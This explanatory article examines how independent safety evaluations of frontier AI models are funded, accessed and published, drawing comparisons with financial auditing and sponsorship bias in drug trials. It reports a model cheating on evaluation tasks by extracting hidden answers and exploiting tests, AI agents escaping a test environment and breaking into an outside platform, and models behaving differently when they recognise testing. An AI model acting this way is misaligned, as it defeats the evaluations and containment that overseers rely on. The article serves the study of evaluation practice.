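# Independent oversight of safety testing paid for by the developers being tested

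## Who tests frontier AI systems and who pays

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards around it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these systems. Before releasing a new system, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it does things its users never asked for. Outside organisations also test it, but they usually need the developer's money, its permission to publish or access to an unreleased model. Independent oversight aims to make the findings trustworthy despite this dependence. Other industries have long faced the same problem (drug makers pay for drug trials, for example), but it is new in AI.

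### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes several types in its *Best Practice* guide for outside testers. A capability evaluation measures performance on set tasks. A propensity evaluation estimates how likely the system is to behave in a certain way. In red-team testing, people attack the system to find its weak points. A human uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only other tools, such as an internet search. For every type, the tester first decides what the test is for and exactly what it measures, then chooses the tasks, then works out which prompts and tools bring out the system's real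 ability. This last step, called capability elicitation, matters because a tester who prompts a system badly may report that it cannot do things it can.

A 2026 test illustrates the process from start to finish. On 26 June, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which lacks the usual refusals. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering, and provided a set-up guide and written answers to METR's questions about risk.

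METR then ran its standard suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model repeatedly used methods the tasks disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative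 long tasks then had no data left.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links levels of capability to required safeguards. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under test. The conclusion is therefore a risk assessment, meaning a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, rather than an evaluation result like the time horizon.

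METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

### From a test result to a release

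According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, its members first assess whether a model's capabilities cross a threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If they do, the developers add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, classifies GPT-5.6 as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore added extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller programs that watch the model as it writes) that can stop an unsafe answer midway. The company had also previewed the model to the US government and, at the government's request, limited initial access to a small group of trusted partners.

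A higher risk rating places more requirements on the developer. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had put its next model, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to reach that level, and the rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The results therefore had consequences, but OpenAI also wrote the thresholds, ran many of the tests and made the decision.

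### Four kinds of tester

OpenAI says that outside testers protect it against "self-confirmation" and provide further evidence for its release decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can check the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. What they get in return depends on the kind of tester.

| Tester | Money from the developer | Access and computing | Help from the developer's staff |
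|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Salaries | Whatever the company allows, including customer data | Daily contact with the people who built the system |
| Paid contractors | Fees, or the costs of the test | By negotiation, up to employee-like access | Set-up and supervision |
| Non-profits that refuse fees | None | Unreleased models and free use of them | Set-up guides, answers to questions, review of drafts |
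| Government institutes | None; the state pays | Unreleased models, sometimes in special configurations | Regular meetings, repairs between rounds of testing |

A developer's own staff can run tests that nobody else can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many subjects. OpenAI also had the model write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often it would break the content rules once released. An outsider without the customer data cannot run that test. But a company that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest, which *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names among the key challenges of the field.

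Paid contractors work for another employer, but their funding still comes from the developer. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will place staff inside Anthropic. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's terms, payment never depends on whether the result is favourable.

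SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. Its work shows that an outside tester can publish unfavorable results even when it depends on the developer's cooperation. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored 68% on a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine percentage points above its predecessor. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for these tests. SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

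METR belongs to the third kind. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on that page and marks twelve of them as partnerships with a developer. The three it did alone all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download. Even a tester that turns down fees depends on developers for access to unreleased models. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep relations with the companies cordial. Its funding looks less precarious than it did. CNBC puts the commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026 at around $71 million, compared with contributions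 of $13.6 million in the whole of 2024.

Government institutes do not need the developers' money either. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's account, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute received special configurations of the system and non-public testing resources, and met OpenAI roughly every week. OpenAI fixed weaknesses and the institute tested again. Governments can also hire outsiders. The European Commission, for example, gave a consortium that includes SecureBio a three-year contract to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI.

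These institutes are publicly funded, but they have no power over a model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute.

### Why people dispute the results

Readers mostly cannot check a safety assessment, because the model is unreleased, the developer's internal test records are private, and some details (how a safeguard works, which biology questions the model answered) would be dangerous to publish. Some outside work is also published by the developer itself. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has sections on tests by two outside evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo Research. After the GPT-5.6 preview, DeepLearning.AI reported in a news item, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*,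 that independent confirmation of OpenAI's results was scarce.

The methods are unsettled too. METR's three figures for one model differ by a factor of more than twenty, entirely because of a scoring choice on which reasonable people could disagree. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI wrote up noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may show whether a model could help build a weapon or may only show that it is good at microbiology. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that they are getting less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Another worry is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, counts evaluation results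 among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

Testing delays the sale of a new model, which gives developers a financial reason to keep it short. A developer may have raised tens of billions of dollars, whereas METR has fewer than fifty full-time staff. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess Astra. SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment, although the Forum's voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The blogger miclchen, citing the system card in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, notes that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may lose future work. His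 argument is about incentives and does not establish that any developer has bent a finding, but outsiders have little means of telling whether one has.

### The incidents of 2026 and the proposed remedies

Until the summer of 2026, mostly specialists made these complaints. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor for a post-mortem, for which METR took no payment, according to CNBC. On 26 August, METR published the report, which covers how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

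Outside testers had mostly checked whether a finished model was safe to release. In this case the testing itself caused harm before any release, so a check in the last week before launch would have come too late. METR had made a related point in its June report, writing that nobody can tell from a traditional pre-release test whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. NPR links the companies' wider use of outside testers to a series of such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of September, both companies had pledged to give evaluators access to their internal work, and six companies had signed a White House accord in which they promise, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

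Letting an evaluator in does not by itself make the evaluator independent. Other industries have tried four devices for that purpose:

- An advisory committee is a standing group that advises on, or oversees, what testers study, who does the work and how, without doing the assessment itself.
- A technical panel is a group of experts that examines the evidence and states a conclusion about the risk.
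- Peer review is the examination of a study's methods and reasoning by experts who did not carry it out, much as METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an unredacted copy in hand.
- A disclosure rule requires someone to make public such things as payments, contract terms, limits on access or unfavourable results.

AI testers already disclose some information voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, unless otherwise noted, its redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much openness as possible by default.

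All four devices can operate inside a multi-stakeholder structure, a body in which industry, government, experts and the public share funding, seats or decisions. Part of this idea is old. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how more than twenty entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has said that in the long term the money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

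## What independence means

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its questions, obtain evidence, reach conclusions and publish them without the company it assesses being able to reward or punish it for the result. A contract that lets an evaluator publish whatever it finds does not make it independent if the developer can respond to a harsh report by not inviting it back. An evaluator whose next project depends on the developer's approval lacks independence even if it has never felt any pressure, because independence depends on what the developer could do.

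### Six parts that can fail separately

Most evaluators are only partly independent. A developer can influence an evaluation by funding it, choosing the tester or the questions, controlling access to evidence or publication of the results, or having personal ties to the evaluator. An evaluator may be protected from some of these influences but not others.

An evaluator's financial independence depends on how much of its income comes from the developer, by any route, and whether the developer can cut that income off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, tightened its rules for auditors partly because of their income from non-audit work. According to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in February 2001, advisory work and similar services brought in about half the revenue of the five largest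 accounting firms, up from 13% in 1981. An auditor that could lose that much other business has a reason to go easy on the audit. Accenture's separate business relationship with Anthropic raises the same concern.

Selection covers who picks the evaluator and who can replace it. A developer that pays a fixed fee can still pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Choice of questions covers the scope and methods of the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, warns that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. Access to evidence covers access to the model itself, internal records and staff. Control of publication covers who can block, cut or delay a report, as OpenAI could when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

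Personal ties, which are common in a small field, include shares in the developer, past jobs there, hopes of a future job and friendships. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A reader would want to know about a past job, even though it does not show bias and may be where the evaluator learned the trade.

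A project can be strong on one part of independence and weak on another. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on a later METR study of the company. He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and also "We redacted a lot". Both statements can be true, because METR could reach its own conclusions while Anthropic controlled much of what readers could check.

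### Competence, neutrality, transparency and third-party status

People often use "independent" as a general word of praise for a tester, which mixes it up with several other qualities.

Independence is separate from competence. Cook (1950), in a speech on the SEC's rules for accountants, said that an accountant could lack independence "despite the highest professional qualifications and the most complete integrity". Conversely, an independent evaluator may prompt a model badly and miss a dangerous capability. US law therefore requires both, and the SEC's *Qualifications of accountants* (2014) describes its purpose as ensuring that auditors are "qualified and independent". In AI the two requirements conflict, because many of the people who can do the work hold shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Business Standard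 reports that METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers even when it has the money.

Independence is different from neutrality, which means having no prior commitment to one answer. A convinced pessimist about AI is not neutral, but is still independent if no developer can reward or punish them. A contractor can be open-minded and still lack independence because it fears losing its only client. The accountants' code of ethics also makes this distinction, listing bias, conflict of interest and undue influence as separate ways an accountant can lose objectivity (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants [IESBA], 2025).

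Transparency helps readers judge a tester's independence, but a tester that discloses its dependence on a developer is still dependent. Confidential work can also be independent, for instance when an auditor reads secret records and publishes only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that openness alone cannot produce well-founded trust in AI developers, because many details are confidential for good reason and require expertise to interpret.

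Third-party status is the weakest of these labels, because it means only that the evaluator works for a different organisation. It still has some value. NTIA's *independent evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says only that outside assessments may add "methodological independence" in appropriate contexts, which is a narrower claim than the word "independent" suggests. An outsider who uses a different test provides this kind of independence even if the developer chose the outsider, paid for the work and edited the report.

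### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer, and they distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. IESBA defines independence of mind, which the SEC calls independence "in fact", as a state of mind that lets a person express a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

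The SEC gives two reasons why an auditor's appearance of independence matters as well as the auditor's state of mind. Nobody can observe another person's objectivity directly, so outsiders have to infer it from circumstances. An audit is also meant to let investors rely on the accounts, and it fails at that if they take the auditor for the company's advocate. Cook had given another reason half a century earlier. He said the most dangerous influences on an accountant's judgement are ones the accountant may not notice. An auditor who honestly denies being influenced can therefore be mistaken.

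An auditor fails the SEC's test of independence in appearance only if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not exercise objective and impartial judgement, so rumour or suspicion is not enough. The test works reasonably well where the facts are available, but in AI they often are not. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators generally work under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret. Without these facts, readers cannot apply the test and can only decide whether to trust the evaluator.

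IESBA also sorts the circumstances that endanger objectivity into five threats:

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain or lose from the result.
- Self-review: the auditor relies on earlier work by the same person or firm, as when an evaluator tests a safeguard it helped to design.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position too far.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic.
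- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively.

Payment is only one source of these threats, which is why an evaluator that turns down fees may still face several of them.

### An unpaid evaluator that needs goodwill

METR takes no payment from the developers it evaluates, but it needs their consent to work on unreleased models. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May 2026 gives an unusually frank account of how that dependence affected the work.

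Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models and a wide range of non-public information, including how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve as a whole. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

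METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise this information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without notice to the reader.

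METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected its own choices. This was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions.

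The report's most serious weakness is probably that companies could leave silently. A company with alarming internal records would have had the strongest reason to leave, and nobody outside would have known that it had ever joined. There is no evidence that this happened, but the arrangement would have hidden it. The unflagged redactions weaken the published conclusions less, because METR had seen the missing material and judged that it did not matter much, though METR called that judgement "subjective". The omitted claims are harder to assess. Any careful author drops weak points, so the omissions bias the report only if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company.

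METR does well on financial independence, but it depends on the developers for access to evidence, and that dependence could affect what it publishes. The developers could end their cooperation, and METR wanted more of it, as shown by the second risk assessment exercise it lists, which ran from August to October 2026. Readers know all this only because METR chose to disclose it. A reasonable reader could accept METR's published conclusions and still doubt that it wrote everything it would have written about companies whose cooperation it did not need.

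### A paid auditor who cannot be dismissed

Suppose a law required a developer to pay an auditor a fixed fee for a fixed term and gave the developer no power to end the contract early. All the money would come from the company being assessed, but the company could not use it to reward or punish the auditor. IESBA lists the threat of dismissal or replacement over a disagreement as a form of intimidation, and this arrangement would remove that threat. IESBA's example concerns accountants employed inside a company, but an outside auditor can face the same threat.

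By the definition above, such an auditor could be more independent than an unpaid evaluator whose access the developer can withdraw, because where the money comes from matters less than who can stop it. The developer would still have some leverage, since it might offer a second term, consulting work or a job afterwards. A long term would also increase the familiarity threat, so protection from dismissal works best with a limit on how long the auditor stays. Evidence from other industries bears on whether payment changes findings in practice.

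### A government tester with voluntary access

No developer pays the UK's AI Security Institute or can dismiss its staff, but a developer can still withhold what the institute needs to check a safety claim, as its test of GPT-5.5 shows. Transformer reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had addressed the weakness and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute could not run the tests needed to check this. The publication of an unfavourable finding counts in favour of the institute's independence, but the most important question at release was whether the repair worked, and the only evidence on that came from OpenAI.

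The institute's lack of power over releases is a weakness, but it is separate from the question of independence. An evaluator can be fully independent without having the power to delay a release, and a powerful regulator can be controlled by the industry it regulates.

A government institute must also be independent of its own government. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from political as well as commercial influence. They prefer private audits to direct government audits, partly because spreading the authority to audit makes politically motivated investigations less likely. A minister who hopes to attract a developer's data centre would have a different motive for interfering but would put the same sort of pressure on the institute's staff.

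### Donors with a strong view on AI risk

Some evaluators avoid developers' money by taking grants from people who consider advanced AI very dangerous. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations. In effect, he argues, the campaigners are lobbying for their sister organisations' funding. He adds that the media, founders and social media users respond well to alarming findings, which pushes evaluators towards tests that might produce them.

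An evaluator funded by donations may be independent of the developer and still have a conflict of interest, because its donors can reward or punish it. Anyone who calls an evaluator independent should therefore specify whom it is independent of. To judge the conflict, one would need to know whether the donors would stop paying after a string of reassuring reports. Donations fund METR, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This one case shows only that donor funding does not always lead to an alarming verdict.

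Leicht also argues that bias is hard to detect from an evaluator's results. A frightening capability is also an impressive one, and developers can benefit when an outsider confirms that their model is powerful, so an alarming report doesn't prove that the evaluator has resisted the developer's influence. He proposes for-profit evaluators that are less attached to a cause and work for clients with no stake in the evaluation industry. He admits that this approach is risky. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already weakened political support for the bill.

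### A critic funded by a rival

If one developer pays a research group to look for faults in a competitor's model, few people would call the group's report independent, with good reason. The group is independent of the competitor in the narrow sense that the competitor has no power over it, but its sponsor has a commercial interest in a bad result. IESBA's advocacy and self-interest threats both apply.

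The report might still be correct. A jailbreak that anyone can reproduce works no matter who paid to find it. The greater risk is in what the group chose to test and which results it withheld, since readers cannot reproduce a result they never see. The group would probably also have to test the public version of the model, because the competitor has no reason to give it further access. The definition is therefore incomplete. Independence from the assessed company is necessary, but readers also need to ask who else gains from the result.

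### Criteria for auditors of frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues offer the fullest set of independence criteria for this field. They borrow heavily from financial auditing and treat expertise as a separate requirement. They don't count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some freedom from the product teams. The table matches their main criteria, including a few they list under rigour, to the parts of independence.

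| Criterion | Part it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment does not depend on results; no single client supplies a large share of revenue; audit firms keep consulting separate | Money | The client may still decide whether to hire the auditor again |
| Lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer; people who move between developers and auditors wait out a cooling-off period; public registers list affiliations and stakes | Personal ties | Friendships, and shares held through investment funds |
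| Contracts follow standard, public terms | Selection, access, publication | The developer may still pick the auditor |
| Auditors choose their methods and can adjust the scope as they learn more | Choice of questions | The contract still sets the starting scope |
| Companies comment on drafts only at set points, and the auditor documents their responses | Publication | Redactions in the public version |

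Some of the criteria need adjusting for AI. In other fields, a client that provides around 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees is considered "material", meaning large enough to threaten the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit is too low for a field with so few possible clients, but they do not propose another. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

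METR easily meets the criteria on money, but it is still under pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Brundage and colleagues write that access to future models currently depends on cooperation, so evaluators may feel that they should avoid findings that would endanger it. In other industries, compulsory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly relieve this pressure. The criteria for individual auditors and firms cannot relieve it, because developers can refuse access regardless of what an auditor owns or earns. Three of the paper's authors work at METR and two at Apollo Research, so they have inside knowledge of the problem and also an interest in how future rules treat evaluators.

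Brundage and colleagues accepted that a fee unrelated to the result does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and mentioned insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as possible sources. They did not recommend any one of these, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

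## How an interested sponsor changes findings

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will sway a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the judgement ought to serve. For a drug researcher, that is valid results and the health of patients, and for an AI evaluator, it is an accurate account of what the system can do. The secondary interest is usually income, but it can also be a career or a friendship. Wanting an income is respectable and becomes a problem only when it can affect the judgement.

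An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, just as a judge has one when her brother is on trial, even if she would sentence him exactly as she would a stranger. Saying so does not accuse either of wrongdoing. Researchers can rarely tell from a single report whether its findings are biased, so they compare many studies of the same subject with different sponsors. If studies paid for by an interested party favour that party more often than other studies do, the difference is a sponsorship effect.

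A sponsor can change findings without fabricating data. It can influence which question researchers ask, what they compare, how much effort they put in, when they stop, how they interpret the results, and whether anyone publishes them.

### Question and comparison

A sponsor can influence findings before any data exist, by choosing a question that suits it. The well-known 16 Cities Study compared how much secondhand smoke people breathe in at work and at home, and concluded that exposure at work was lower. From 1996 the tobacco industry cited this to argue that restrictions on smoking at work were unnecessary. That doesn't follow, because exposure at home has no bearing on whether a smoking ban at work would help. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) traced the study's origins using internal industry documents and court records. In *Environmental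 Tobacco Smoke*, a later reply to a critic, Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) summarised their findings that the study grew out of a plan to block any federal workplace standard on secondhand smoke, and that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds originated the study and exercised substantial control throughout.

They also objected to the study pooling workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, because this makes the average workplace look cleaner than one where people smoke freely. By their own analysis of the data, smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

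Drug trials usually compare the drug under study with another drug, whose dose can affect the result. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites work by Rochon and colleagues on trials that gave the two drugs in unequal doses. Most of these trials used the higher dose for the drug under study, which may have made the manufacturer's product look better than it was.

A sponsor can also choose a test that its product is likely to pass. A non-inferiority trial, for example, tests only whether a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) covers 319 trials published in 2011 that compared treatments directly, 182 of them funded by companies. Of the 57 company-funded trials that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 got the result the sponsor wanted. Of all 182 company-funded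 trials, 23 had two industry sponsors, and only three truly pitted rivals against each other.

The same choices arise in AI. The result of a human uplift study depends on what the group without the new AI system may use. If that group has an older AI model as well as internet search, the new system will seem to add less danger. That comparison may be right for some purposes, so a reader could easily miss that it also helps the developer.

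### Effort and stopping point

A drug company usually wants a trial to find a benefit, whereas a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities often hopes to find none. An evaluator can produce that result by not looking very hard.

Suppose an AI system completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ.

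| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success | Highest success rate still plausible after no successes (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 1.5% |

If a system completes a task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who runs 30 attempts will more likely than not report that the system never completed it. With 200 attempts, the evaluator will almost certainly see at least one success. Whoever sets the testing budget can therefore shape the finding without falsifying anything. A 2% success rate matters if a malicious user can keep trying, because 100 attempts would give that user an 87% chance of at least one success.

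An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting the upper bound in the last column of the table. "No successes in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%" is much less reassuring than "the system could not do it". However, the bound accounts only for bad luck, not for poor prompting. If better prompts and tools raised the success rate from 2% to 10%, 30 attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time. The time an evaluator has to improve its prompts can therefore matter as much as the number of attempts, and the developer often controls both.

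SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra because it lacked time. Developers may decide whether outsiders do extra testing at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication. In the version it reviewed, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

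Choosing when to stop testing can produce a misleading result even when every round is conducted honestly. Suppose a developer makes 30 attempts to get past its safeguards, adjusts the safeguards if any attempt succeeds, and repeats this until a round has no successes. If the adjustments do nothing and each attempt still has a 2% chance of success, the developer has about a 91% chance of getting a clean round within three rounds. A careful team would also fix a fault and test again, so the procedure itself isn't suspicious. But a reader who sees only the last round cannot tell whether the safeguards improved or the clean result was due to chance.

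Stopping early can create false positives too. A researcher who checks the data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the result passes the usual 5% significance test will find an effect about 14% of the time when none exists.

### Interpretation and non-publication

Researchers can write different conclusions from the same results. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) examined this in 370 trials. The trial reports recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice in 51% of trials funded by for-profit organisations and 16% of those funded by non-profits. A better drug would deserve more recommendations, so the analysis adjusted for the size of the treatment effect and for adverse events. After adjustment, the odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high in the for-profit trials (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4).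 The difference therefore seems to come partly from how people described their results.

AI evaluations leave plenty of room for interpretation. METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a less forthcoming evaluator could have published only one.

Finally, a sponsor can keep an unwelcome result from readers. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine was no better than a placebo. Probably more often, nobody writes the article. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, describes how this can affect the published record. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, paid for fourteen trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one.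 For psychiatric drugs as a whole, Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias, meaning that trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug looked good.

### Drug and device trials

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

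The review reports risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies reached favourable results equally often.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
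| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | No grade given |

If half of all independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. This is a real difference, but sponsorship is far from guaranteeing a favourable result. The last row again suggests that sponsorship affects interpretation, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

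The row on harms is the most relevant to AI safety, but its evidence is the weakest. Four papers are too few to show whether sponsors' studies understate harm, and the interval runs from a sizeable effect in the opposite direction to nearly a threefold increase. The pooled evidence mostly shows that companies' studies overstate benefits. It is reasonable to expect that they also understate dangers, but this review doesn't establish that.

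Newer figures suggest that favourable results remain common. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding. However, these are the most cited trials, and doctors may cite a trial partly because it found that something works.

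### Mobile phones and passive smoking

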